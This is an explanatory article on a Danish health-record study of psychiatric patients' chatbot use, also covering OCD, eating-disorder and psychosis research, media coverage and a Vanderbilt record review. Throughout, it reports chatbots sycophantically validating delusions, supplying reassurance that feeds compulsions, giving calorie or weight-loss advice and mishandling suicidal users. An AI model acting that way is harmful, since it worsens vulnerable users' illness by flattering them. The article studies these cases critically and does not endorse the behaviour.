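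The search could find only the chatbot use that staff had written down, and staff did not routinely ask about it. The pandemic came up without prompting in 2020, when it was disrupting appointments. Chatbot use is private, and a patient who believes ChatGPT has entrusted him with a secret has a reason not to mention it. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there were more cases, but the notes don't show how many.

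Patients may also disclose only part of their chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use large language models, notes that in some reported cases the clinician knew about the chatbot but not what the patient had told it. Such a patient could be among the 126 but not the 38, because the two readers would have had no grounds for counting him if the clinician had written only that he "uses ChatGPT in the evenings".

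### Approval, consent and closed data

None of the patients gave consent for the search. The region's Legal Office approved the study and waived the consent requirement under section 46(2) of the Danish Health Act. In Denmark, studies that use only health records are also exempt from research ethics committee review.

Consent is nevertheless the starting point in Danish law. Sundhedsministeriet, the health ministry, explains the exception in a letter, *Svar på henvendelse vedrørende fortolkning af sundhedslovens § 46* (2022). A regional council may release records without consent to a researcher for a specific project of significant public interest, on terms that the council sets. It must consider whether the project can produce knowledge that applies beyond the cases under study and matters for something like treatment or diagnosis. Under the ministry's earlier guidance for applicants, *Vejledning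 om ansøgningsproceduren i forbindelse med videregivelse af patientjournaloplysninger* (Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet, 2020), researchers apply to the region where they work, and the council has 35 days to deal with a complete application.

There is a good practical case for the waiver. Contacting 53,974 people would have been a large undertaking for a brief report without funding, and refusals would have distorted the result. A man who believes that an intelligence agency is watching him is unlikely to let strangers search his psychiatric file, and the researchers were looking for patients like him. The intrusion was also smaller than the figure of 53,974 suggests, because a computer searched the notes and the two readers assessed only those on 126 patients.

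The exception mostly covers notes written before the date of approval. According to the health ministry, authorities have allowed the release of later notes only in rare cases, such as COVID-19 research. Anyone who wanted to monitor chatbot harms in these records as they occur would therefore need an unusually strong justification or have to keep applying.

Danish privacy law also prevents the researchers from sharing the notes. They were not allowed to describe the exact symptoms of the 38 patients, and they withheld the size of any category with fewer than five people. In a region of 1.4 million people, one sentence about an unusual delusion could let a neighbour or colleague recognise the patient. These restrictions mean that readers cannot check the researchers' decisions against the notes themselves.

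An independent check is still possible in principle. The researchers stated in the Ukraine study that employees of the region could use its data for research if the Legal Office approved. If the same rule applies to the chatbot study, psychiatrists in the region who had no part in it could rate the 181 notes again. Based on the average note length that Hansen and colleagues found in this service, the notes would total about 13,000 words, which a careful reader could finish in an afternoon.

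## What did the notes say about the patients' chatbot use?

Delusions were the most common problem among the 38 patients, with 11 cases, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The other 16 patients fell into seven categories with fewer than five people each.

| Dominant type of symptom | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
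| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, hypomania or mixed state | fewer than 5 |
| Obsessions or compulsions | fewer than 5 |
| Depression | fewer than 5 |
| Anxiety | fewer than 5 |
| Other symptoms | fewer than 5 |
| ADHD-related symptoms | fewer than 5 |
| Unspecific stress | fewer than 5 |
| **Total** | **38** |

A mixed state combines manic and depressive symptoms, and ADHD stands for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Because each patient got only one label, more than 11 of them may have had delusions. The ranking is also uncertain because there were so few patients. If delusions and suicidality were equally common in such notes, 17 cases would still split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 about a third of the time.

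Privacy rules kept the smaller numbers out of the paper, because a small count can identify a patient. If a table showed exactly one patient with a certain problem, someone who knew that a colleague attended the service and talked a lot about ChatGPT might guess it was him and learn what was wrong with him.

The researchers give no case histories and say only that the notes resembled accounts published elsewhere. In those accounts, chatbots became the subject of a delusion or strengthened it, or reinforced mania. People also asked chatbots about suicide, used them to help restrict or count calories, or used them compulsively to relieve obsessions. The researchers give no comparable description for depression, anxiety, ADHD or stress, so it is unclear what chatbots may have contributed in those cases.

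The researchers mention calories as a theme in chatbot use by patients with eating disorders, but they don't say that it applied to all five of these patients or that anyone's disorder became worse as a result. In a news article, Petrova writes that all five used chatbots to fixate on calorie counting and that this worsened their disorders.

Even without the privacy rules, there might not have been much more to report. There were 181 matching notes on 126 patients, so at least 71 patients had only one.

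### Age and sex

| | All patients | Any mention of a chatbot | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 53,974 | 126 | 38 |
| Women | 52% | 51% | 39% |
| Median age | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Middle half of ages | 17 to 44 | 21 to 37 | 22 to 39 |

The lower share of women among the 38 looks striking, but it may be chance. It amounts to 15 women, where a random draw from the service's patients would be expected to include about 20. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies from one random sample to another, is:

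√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.081, or about 8 percentage points

The gap between 52 per cent and 39 per cent is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously.

It may be fairer to compare the 38 with the other 88 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Going by the percentages, 49 of those 88 (56 per cent) were women. That gap is larger, at about 1.7 standard errors, but it still isn't convincing evidence that chatbots are more dangerous for men.

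Patients with a chatbot mention had almost the same median age as the service's patients overall, but their ages were less spread out. A quarter of the service's patients were 17 or younger, while the youngest quarter of those with a chatbot mention included patients up to 21. This group also had relatively few older patients. Perhaps young adults used chatbots more or were more willing to tell staff about it. The 38 patients with possible harm were about as old as the rest of the 126, so age doesn't seem to distinguish them from patients with other kinds of use.

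### Delusions and mania

The examples in the rest of this section come from other published work, and none describes a patient in the Danish study.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that chatbots' tendency to agree with users appears to "contribute significantly" to strengthening grandiose delusions or paranoia that a person already has.

But the 11 patients may also include people whose delusions were about the chatbot, and the paper does not give the number of each kind.

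*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, shows how hard it can be to isolate the chatbot's part. The clinicians attributed the patient's manic psychosis to a substance. They saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause. They also warn that chatbots may give advice that conflicts with clinical recommendations. Such advice could turn a patient against treatment that was working.

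A bare count like the Danish one would have told readers nothing about the substance.

Østergaard suggested, among other things, that chatbots might worsen mania by matching the user's elation and keeping them from sleeping. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbot safety, also lists disrupted sleep, along with compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, as harms possible even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. It describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A single clinical note can easily miss such a gradual change, since it might record only that the patient had been up all night with ChatGPT.

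### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

A chatbot can harm someone with OCD by giving a correct and kind answer. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* why this might interfere with exposure and response prevention, the psychological treatment for OCD with the most evidence. In this treatment, patients face whatever triggers the obsession and refrain from the compulsion.

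In treatment, the man who worries in bed about his front door would stay in bed without checking it. He expects a burglary, nothing happens, and over many nights he learns that he can leave the doubt unresolved. If he asks ChatGPT instead, it may tell him that he almost certainly locked the door out of habit. He feels better immediately, but he doesn't learn that he can bear the doubt, and he will probably ask again the next night.

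Relatives often get drawn into giving the same reassurance, and symptoms tend to worsen when they do. But a therapist can teach relatives to stop. Zaboski and colleagues argue that a therapist usually cannot bring a chatbot into the treatment this way, and that a chatbot may also seem more certain than a relative. The user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the fear exactly. A sycophantic chatbot may even go along with the fear. If asked whether someone could have caught HIV from a door handle, it might list improbable ways this could happen, in a soothing tone.

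The three psychiatry researchers present all these ideas as hypotheses. No study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what patients learn in treatment. The researchers also acknowledge that a person who gave instant, confident and unlimited answers would do the same harm, and that a chatbot that hedged more should do less harm.

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD and classified 31 as describing compulsions that involved AI. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed things to them or had them make decisions. One poster wrote that friends probably thought the OCD had improved because the questions had stopped, but the questions were now going to ChatGPT. A clinician who relied on what the family had noticed might make the same mistake.

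The posts described mixed experiences. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering requests for reassurance, while another said that it had encouraged compulsions. Someone else wrote that asking AI for reassurance always ended a spiral of obsessive thoughts. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because compulsions such as seeking reassurance usually bring temporary relief.

Barkhuff coded the posts alone and chose those that the forum's search ranked most relevant, so 31 in 100 is not an estimate of how many people with OCD use chatbots this way. Thirty-five posts described obsessions about AI, such as a fear of being wrongly accused of using it to cheat, which a person can have without ever using a chatbot.

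People with OCD also looked for reassurance online long before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, by the Dublin psychiatrists Friars and Flynn (2025), compares chatbots with the Google search bar, which already let patients look up the same worry repeatedly. In *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, an interview study, one participant described spending hours every day researching diet after seeing videos that linked a favourite food to liver disease. A Danish patient who checked things with ChatGPT might otherwise have used Google.

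Still, a chatbot may reassure people more effectively. One of Barkhuff's posters found that ChatGPT got into specifics in a way Google did not. Friars and Flynn add that a chatbot adapts each reply to the question and gives none of the social cues that lead a person to stop asking.

### Calories and eating disorders

Ordinary diet advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in these illnesses. One of them, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, said a chatbot's answer might follow the guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population". Another, Brittany Matheson, said a doughnut could be the healthiest breakfast for someone with anorexia.

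A patient with anorexia may also treat a general figure as a strict rule. If she asks why she needs so many calories, a clinician might ask what worries her about eating instead of debating the number, but a chatbot will usually answer the question. She can then use the answer to argue against her meal plan, and ask for another figure the next day.

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States shut down Tessa, its own chatbot for people with eating disorders, after it gave users weight-loss advice. The association said it had planned for Tessa to use a limited set of prewritten replies, and that the technology provider had switched to generative AI without its knowledge.

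Winecoff and Klyman also describe a ten-day trial of a chatbot for managing eating disorders. Participants valued being able to talk without being judged, and they trusted the chatbot highly. But it sometimes focused their attention on weight or supported their dieting. Their trust made the chatbot useful, but may also have made them less likely to question its bad advice.

A newer test suggests that chatbots give safer answers when users say they are ill. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three downloadable models, Gemma, GLM and Qwen. Some questions came with a short invented biography of the user. Another AI model graded the replies for seven kinds of risk. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the question came without a biography. Adding an explicit sign of an eating disorder raised average safety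 scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

This is a problem because many people with eating disorders do not think they are ill, or do not want to say so. The forum questions often contained hints, such as community slang for a goal weight, but the models did not reliably respond to them. The models also gave less safe replies to users whose biographies mentioned a high body mass index (weight relative to height), by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. An eating disorder can be serious at any weight, so some people who needed caution were less likely to get it.

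The replies may have been worse than these scores indicate. Compared with a clinician who rated a sample, the AI grader underestimated the risk in 18 per cent of the ratings and overestimated it in 7 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested only the first reply, and safety may decline in longer conversations.

Older models also did badly. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024. The clinician on their team rated 268 replies and judged up to about 30 per cent of the replies to neutral requests unsafe. The figure rose to 68.2 per cent in risky contexts, such as when a user mentioned an eating disorder or falsely claimed medical authority. These models date from the period of the Danish notes, but none powered ChatGPT. The researchers also included requests that clinicians thought a chatbot should never fulfil, so the figures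 do not describe typical conversations about food.

Chatbots might also contribute to problems in people who do not yet have an eating disorder. HealthDay's *AI generated meal plans for dieting teens could be harmful, study warns* describes a test in which five free chatbots wrote meal plans for four imaginary 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The lead researcher, Ayşe Betül Bilen, warned that following such "unbalanced or overly restrictive" plans could affect teenagers' growth and eating behaviour. The test involved no real teenagers, so it could not show whether anyone would follow the plans or become ill.

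### Suicidality and self-harm

The notes on the six patients in this category are especially hard to interpret. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide is probably already at risk, so a note about the question may record a warning sign rather than an effect of the chatbot. The question would still be important for the clinician to know about.

The chatbot could make things worse by agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless, providing dangerous information, or continuing the conversation when a friend would have gone to get help. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that general-purpose models vary in how they respond to suicidal crises and that some replies don't follow established principles of suicide prevention.

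*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Nine warned that chatbots are unsuitable for high-risk patients, including people at risk of suicide, partly because chatbots may reinforce harmful beliefs. These nine were conceptual articles, which set out arguments and did not measure outcomes.

The best-known examples come from lawsuits over users who died after chatbots allegedly reinforced their suicidal thoughts. Diel and colleagues point out that no court has ruled on these allegations and that they cannot establish cause. We also cannot infer from them what happened to the six Danish patients, whose notes may have described anything from a single question to a long exchange.

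### Helpful and practical uses

Olsen and her co-authors also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health. These patients learned about their illness, used the chatbot for something like talk therapy, sought company when lonely, or entered their symptoms and asked what they might mean. The researchers separately counted 20 patients who got help with practical tasks, which they thought was more likely to do good than harm.

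The word "seemed" matters because the notes are no better as evidence of benefit than as evidence of harm. The researchers add that companies have generally not developed or validated their chatbots for mental health purposes, and that it is unclear who would be liable for bad advice.

The same behaviour could also end up in either count. A patient who asks ChatGPT what her palpitations mean may be learning about panic attacks, but if she has OCD and asks every hour, she may be feeding a compulsion. A lonely man's evening chats could comfort him or give him a reason to stop calling his brother.

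The groups of 38, 32 and 20 patients total 90, which leaves 36 of the 126 if no patient belongs to more than one group. The researchers do not say whether the groups overlap. They easily could, since a man whose delusions ChatGPT had strengthened might also have used it to write to his landlord, and then more than 36 patients would remain. The paper does not describe the remaining patients, but some of their notes may have mentioned a chatbot only in passing.

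Helpful and practical uses outnumber harmful ones by as much as 52 to 38, but these counts don't show whether chatbots do more good than harm, because help with a letter hardly makes up for a psychotic relapse. The count of helpful uses is also probably far too low. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites estimates that roughly 25 to 50 per cent of people use chatbots for their mental health. Some of these estimates cover the general population and others only people who already use chatbots, and according to the study there are hardly any for patients. But even a much lower share of the service's 53,974 patients would be thousands of people, compared with the 32 in the notes. Østergaard's "tip of the iceberg" may apply even more to helpful uses than to harmful ones, because staff have more reason to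 write down that a chatbot seems to be feeding a delusion than that it helped someone plan the week's shopping.

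## Does the study show that chatbots caused the harm?

The study does not show that chatbots caused the harm. Olsen and her co-authors write that the notes are "by no means, evidence of a causal effect", mainly because nobody knows what would have happened to the 38 patients if they had not used a chatbot.

The effect of a chatbot on a patient is the difference between how the patient fares with it and how they would have fared without it. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, the counterfactual, so they usually estimate it from similar people who did not use a chatbot. The Aarhus study has no such comparison group. The 53,848 patients whose notes do not mention a chatbot can't serve as one, because many of them were surely using chatbots without anyone writing it down. The 88 patients with a mention but no apparent harm can't either, because the readers separated them from the 38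 with apparent harm by looking for harm.

Timing is also poor evidence in a psychiatric service. People tend to seek care when they are getting worse, so almost any new habit will seem to have come just before a decline. To use invented figures, if one in ten of the 53,974 patients regularly used a chatbot and one in ten of those users got markedly worse, about 540 patients would have got worse while using one, even if chatbots had no effect. The readers looked for some sign that the chatbot had contributed, so the 38 cases are not simply coincidences of this kind, but in a short note that sign may be only somebody's impression.

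### Illness, sleep and other causes

A nurse in an emergency department might write that a patient with bipolar disorder has been up all week planning a business with ChatGPT. That note would not show whether the chats kept the patient awake and fed her excitement until she became manic, or whether the mania came first and she wrote to ChatGPT during nights when she would not have slept anyway.

People who are becoming psychotic may also turn to chatbots because of their symptoms. Diel and colleagues report that people in a first psychotic episode often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions early on, and that they can use a chatbot instead. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the psychologist Julia Sheffield describes people in early psychosis as "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. She thinks this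 is why they are so vulnerable to chatbots, but it is also a reason to expect people who were already falling ill to use chatbots heavily.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, raise the possibility that chatbot use shapes a patient's symptoms without being the main cause of the illness. Chatbot use could still do serious harm in such a case if it strengthened a delusion or delayed treatment.

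Other factors may lead to both chatbot use and illness, or coincide with them. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report, describes a woman whose delusions returned after she had left hospital. Her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had also resumed long conversations with ChatGPT and recently lost sleep because of air travel. Any of these might have contributed. She had found the newer version of ChatGPT "much harder to manipulate", which makes sycophancy a less obvious explanation for the relapse.

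Lack of sleep is especially hard to account for because it may be a separate cause of symptoms or the means by which a chatbot does harm. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who came to believe that her husband was secretly communicating with her through a chatbot. She had been using it for several hours a day, often late at night, and was chronically short of sleep. She was also unhappy in her marriage, caring for a two-year-old with recurrent infections and under pressure about returning to work.

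If stress was keeping the patient awake, researchers would want to adjust for sleep to avoid blaming the chatbot for the effects of sleep loss. But if the chats were keeping her awake, that adjustment would hide part of the harm they did. Her recovery doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused harm, because her treatment combined antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot.

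Drugs raise a similar problem, and the Danish paper does not report how many of the 38 patients had taken any.

### What staff chose to write down

Staff had no instruction to record chatbot use, so they presumably mentioned it mostly when it seemed to matter. This can make chatbots look harmful even if they are not. For example, 1,000 patients might use chatbots, and 100 of them might get worse for unrelated reasons. If staff mentioned the chatbot for 30 per cent of the patients who got worse and 3 per cent of the others, the records would include 30 users who got worse and 27 who did not. More than half of the recorded users would have got worse, compared with 10 per cent of all users.

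The Danish figure of 38 patients in 126 is a very poor measure of the risk to chatbot users, because it depends so heavily on what staff chose to record.

### Delusions about chatbots

The readers were also instructed to count a patient if a chatbot "is object for" delusions, meaning that the delusions are about the chatbot. Talking to ChatGPT may have made such a patient ill, or the patient may already have been ill and fitted a famous new technology into his or her beliefs.

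These two notes are invented:

- **Invented note A:** "Patient believes the police read everything he types into ChatGPT, which he uses for recipes. Believed the same about his television in 2019 and his telephone in 2022."
- **Invented note B:** "Patient believes ChatGPT is a living being that has chosen her. No earlier psychosis. Has written to it every night for six weeks. Her sister has read the chats and says it told the patient it had been waiting for her."

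Both notes meet the rule, so each would add one patient to the delusions category. But the man in note A believed the police were watching him before ChatGPT existed. Without ChatGPT, he would probably suspect some other device. ChatGPT may have made his fear worse, but the note contains no sign that it did.

Note B is much stronger evidence, because the woman's belief resembles what the chatbot reportedly wrote and a relative has read the conversation. Such notes should be more common if chatbots feed delusions than if they don't. But the note does not record whether the belief came before the chats, whether she had stopped sleeping or whether she had taken drugs.

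The 11 Danish patients with delusions could all resemble the man, or all resemble the woman. In the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by creating a separate category for patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no documented chatbot use.

Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four kinds of case that existing reports cannot reliably tell apart:

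- a psychotic illness that takes its theme from AI
- psychosis that AI-related stress sets off in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held idea that a sycophantic chatbot reinforces, but that falls short of psychosis
- a mood disorder with psychosis, such as psychotic mania, in which the symptoms have an AI theme.

The man in note A probably belongs to the first group. The woman in note B could belong to any of the last three, or even to the first if her illness began before the chats.

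### Two centuries of technology in delusions

New technologies have long appeared in delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces this history back to an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on mysterious "influencing machines" that resembled the most advanced technology of the time.

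Later researchers found the same pattern in hospital archives. In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control increased after radio and television arrived. In American records from 1913 to 1999, delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar became more common. Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that culture shapes what a delusion is about while basic themes such as persecution and surveillance persist. These records concern the content of delusions in people who were already patients, so they do not show that radio made anyone ill.

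Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of people whose delusions involved the internet even though they had no experience with computers or the internet. A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the patient had a harmful conversation with it.

Such delusions are also common. At an American outpatient programme for psychosis, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions mentioned new technology between 2016 and 2024, and the odds of doing so rose by about 15 per cent with each later year of admission. Those patients were not typical of a whole psychiatric service. But even if only 1,000 of the Danish patients had delusions, and half of these involved technology, the 11 cases in the Aarhus study would be about 2 per cent of those 500. ChatGPT could easily appear in that many delusions just because it is well known.

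Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers, and Bokhari and colleagues think this may sometimes allow it to help shape a delusion as well as supply the theme. For example, the software developer began to suspect her husband when the chatbot's replies seemed uncannily close to what she wished he would say. Her delusion was about the chatbot, and its replies also gave her the material for it.

Bokhari and colleagues also acknowledge that pathoplasticity is hard to disprove, since its supporters can count every new technological theme as confirmation. They suggest that researchers publish predictions in advance about which themes will appear or disappear with which technologies. Until somebody does this, the history of radio and television is a good reason to doubt that chatbots caused harm in the 11 cases, but it can't show that they didn't.

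### How the claim changed in the news

In the paper, Olsen and her co-authors write that notes on 38 patients were "compatible with" potentially harmful consequences, which means that harm is one explanation that fits the notes. They were slightly less careful in the abstract of their preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, where they express doubt only with the word "potentially", referring to 38 patients for whom chatbot use "had potentially harmful consequences".

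Aarhus University went further in its press release, which said the researchers had found delusions that were "likely worsened" by interactions with chatbots. The researchers had not estimated how likely this was for any patient. The university was more cautious in the headline, where it said only that chatbots "may worsen mental illness".

Some journalists reported background material from the paper as findings. Dupré, in *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*, an article for the online magazine Futurism, wrote that the researchers had determined that chatbot use, "particularly intensive, prolonged use", appeared to deepen patients' symptoms. She also reported as a finding that the risks may be "severe or even fatal" for some people. Both points come from the paper's introduction, which summarises earlier work. The study's results include no data on how long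 anyone used a chatbot and report no deaths.

Dupré also changed the meaning of a quotation from Østergaard by making "intensive chatbot use" the subject of his sentence, which was about chatbots' tendency to validate users' beliefs. *Paranoid?*, an article in the Australian trade publication Medical Republic, repeats the claims about intensive use and fatal risk in nearly the same words, so one article probably drew on the other. A reader who found both might reasonably think that two journalists had read the paper and reached the same conclusions.

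In the Fortune article *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, Gioino (2026) wrote that a "very high percentage" of the cases involved delusions and mania. These were the dominant symptoms in at most 15 of the 38 patients (39 per cent). She also wrote that the study found an increase in suicidal thoughts, but the researchers had no earlier measurement to compare with.

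Dupré and Gioino both compare the 32 apparently constructive cases with the nearly 54,000 patient records, which makes benefits look extremely rare. The 38 possible harms came from the same records, so they look about as rare by that measure.

The most extreme version of the causal claim appears in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), includes an AI-generated explanation stating that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health "and even suicides", and that the study provides evidence of "realized harm". The study supports neither claim. The page has a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who counts the database's entries will count this one as an incident in which AI did harm.

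Petrova covered the study carefully, telling her readers that the patients might have got worse even without a chatbot and that the rate of harm is still unknown.

### Reasons to take the result seriously

Østergaard had warned about delusions in 2023, and they were the largest category in the notes, the dominant problem in 29 per cent of the 38 cases. A prediction made in advance deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards, but how much more depends on how common delusions are among all the service's patients, which the paper does not report. If a similar share of them had delusions, choosing patients at random would be expected to give a similar result. The instructions also gave delusions as the first example of what to look for.

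Two people judged the notes independently, so the count does not depend on one person's reading. But this doesn't help establish what caused the harm, because both readers could correctly judge that a note met the criterion and still be wrong about why the patient had become ill.

A greater strength is that the notes came from clinicians, not the press. Most of the well-known press stories about chatbots and delusions appeared from May 2025 onwards, only weeks before the notes end, so staff had little reason to expect such cases for most of the study period.

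The proposed mechanism is also plausible. So many people use chatbots for so many hours that it would be surprising if sycophancy never made anyone worse. Chatbots probably contributed to the symptoms of at least a few of the 38 patients, but that judgement rests as much on what we know about chatbots and delusions as on the patients' notes.

### Studies that could test cause

Researchers could compare patients with themselves by recording each patient's chatbot use and symptoms every week, then checking whether symptoms worsened more often after weeks of heavy use than after weeks of light use. In an invented example, if a relapse followed 40 of 1,000 heavy-use weeks and 80 of 4,000 light-use weeks, the relapse rate would be 4 per cent after heavy use and 2 per cent after light use.

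This comparison rules out stable differences between patients, such as genetic risk or childhood trauma, as explanations, but not things that change from week to week. A patient may sleep badly, start writing to ChatGPT at night and relapse a week later because of the lost sleep. Early symptoms may also increase chatbot use before anyone recognises the relapse, so the researchers would need to measure both sleep and early symptoms.

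Researchers could also match each heavy user with a patient of the same age, sex, diagnosis and history of admissions who rarely uses chatbots, and follow both for a year. They would need to ask every patient about chatbot use at the start, before anyone knows who will get worse, so that the results don't depend on staff mentioning chatbots mainly when something has gone wrong.

If 20 per cent of light users relapsed within a year and heavy use raised this to 25 per cent, such a study would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A service with nearly 54,000 patients might have enough of both. But heavy users may be lonelier or more distressed than the light users they are matched with, in ways that the records do not capture, and researchers could mistake the effects of loneliness or distress for those of the chatbot.

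With chat logs, researchers could see whether the patient or the chatbot first introduced an idea, how the chatbot responded, and whether the patient became more certain afterwards. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University plan to compare patients' logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If logs had been available for the 11 Danish patients, researchers might have been able to distinguish those who resemble the man in note A from those who resemble the woman in note B. But even a complete log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and patients who fear surveillance may refuse to share their logs.

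Random assignment is the best way to control for illness, sleep, drugs and loneliness together, because on average it spreads them evenly between the groups. Giving patients a more sycophantic chatbot would be hard to justify, but researchers could recruit patients who already use chatbots and randomly assign half of them to a version that agrees less readily and questions unusual beliefs. If delusions weakened more in that group than in the patients who kept the ordinary version, that would be good evidence that a chatbot's agreement does harm.

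This trial would test only the effect of a chatbot's agreeableness. Both groups could still stay up all night using the chatbot, so any harm from lost sleep could affect them equally and would not show up in the comparison. To measure that harm, researchers would need a third group whose chatbot stops replying at bedtime.

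## Have other clinicians found the same thing?

Clinicians elsewhere have described patients whose symptoms worsened alongside chatbot use, but mostly one patient at a time. The closest parallel to the Aarhus study is a record review from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which Bergson and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The Aarhus study is the only earlier analysis of this kind they cite.

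### The Vanderbilt record review

Bergson and colleagues started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They searched progress notes from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, to 15 April 2026 for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, threw out incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups:

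- 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis, which the researchers call AI psychosis
- 17 patients with neutral use, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes
- 28 patients who had worked AI into a delusion but had no documented chatbot use.

The researchers also judged what role the chatbot had played for each of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, using four types that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed in a Lancet journal. One co-author, Spencer Roux, worked to bring in the patient's perspective, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

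| Type | Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | develops a harmful story with the person over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The raters agreed on the type 83.3 per cent of the time, well above the 47 per cent or so expected if they had assigned types at random in the proportions shown here (a kappa of roughly 0.68). But they could agree and still be wrong, because an amplifier differs from a catalyst mainly in whether the person was healthy beforehand, and early psychosis can go unnoticed for months.

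The notes describe no cases of a chatbot and a patient building a story together, but this probably reflects the limits of the notes more than what happened with the patients. Someone has to read the conversation to see it, and a clinician's summary may record only that ChatGPT agreed. Bergson and colleagues call for studies with chat logs to clarify the mechanisms.

Bergson and colleagues found that 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61 per cent) were in a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 neutral users (18 per cent) and 8 of 28 patients with AI delusions but no documented use (29 per cent). They suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable.

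Part of the difference may come from what clinicians ask and record. A clinician who meets a patient in a first episode has to find out how it began, and will often ask the family what the patient has been doing. If a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years says that an AI controls him, the clinician may write that down without asking further. Clinicians would then be more likely to record chatbot use in new patients, and only patients with documented use could enter the AI psychosis group.

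A first psychotic episode is not necessarily a first mental illness. Twenty-four of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one too, unless the records counted treatment for the episode itself. The raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases, so they did not think chatbots had made many healthy people psychotic.

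Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. Some of this concentration would be expected anyway, because about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release and more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study design cannot establish causation.

### Comparing Tennessee with Denmark

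The Danish figure most comparable to Vanderbilt's 28 is the 11 patients with delusions, perhaps plus a few of those whose main problem was mania, rather than the full 38. Olsen and her co-authors counted patients with any psychiatric problem, including eating disorders and OCD, while Bergson and colleagues counted only those with a psychotic diagnosis.

Even these two numbers were counted under different rules. The Danish readers asked whether chatbot use *potentially contributed* to symptoms, and they could include a patient whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. At Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose documented use had made their psychosis worse. The choice of definition can change the count a great deal. If they had also counted the 28 patients with AI delusions but no documented use, their total would have doubled to 56, though the Danish rule would not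 have included all of these patients, since a delusion about "AI" need not involve a chatbot.

The Vanderbilt rule only partly solves the problem. The invented man described earlier uses ChatGPT for recipes and thinks the police read what he types. His use is documented, so a rater would have to choose between neutral use and AI psychosis of the "object" type. The choice depends on whether ChatGPT made his fear worse, which the rater can't tell from his note.

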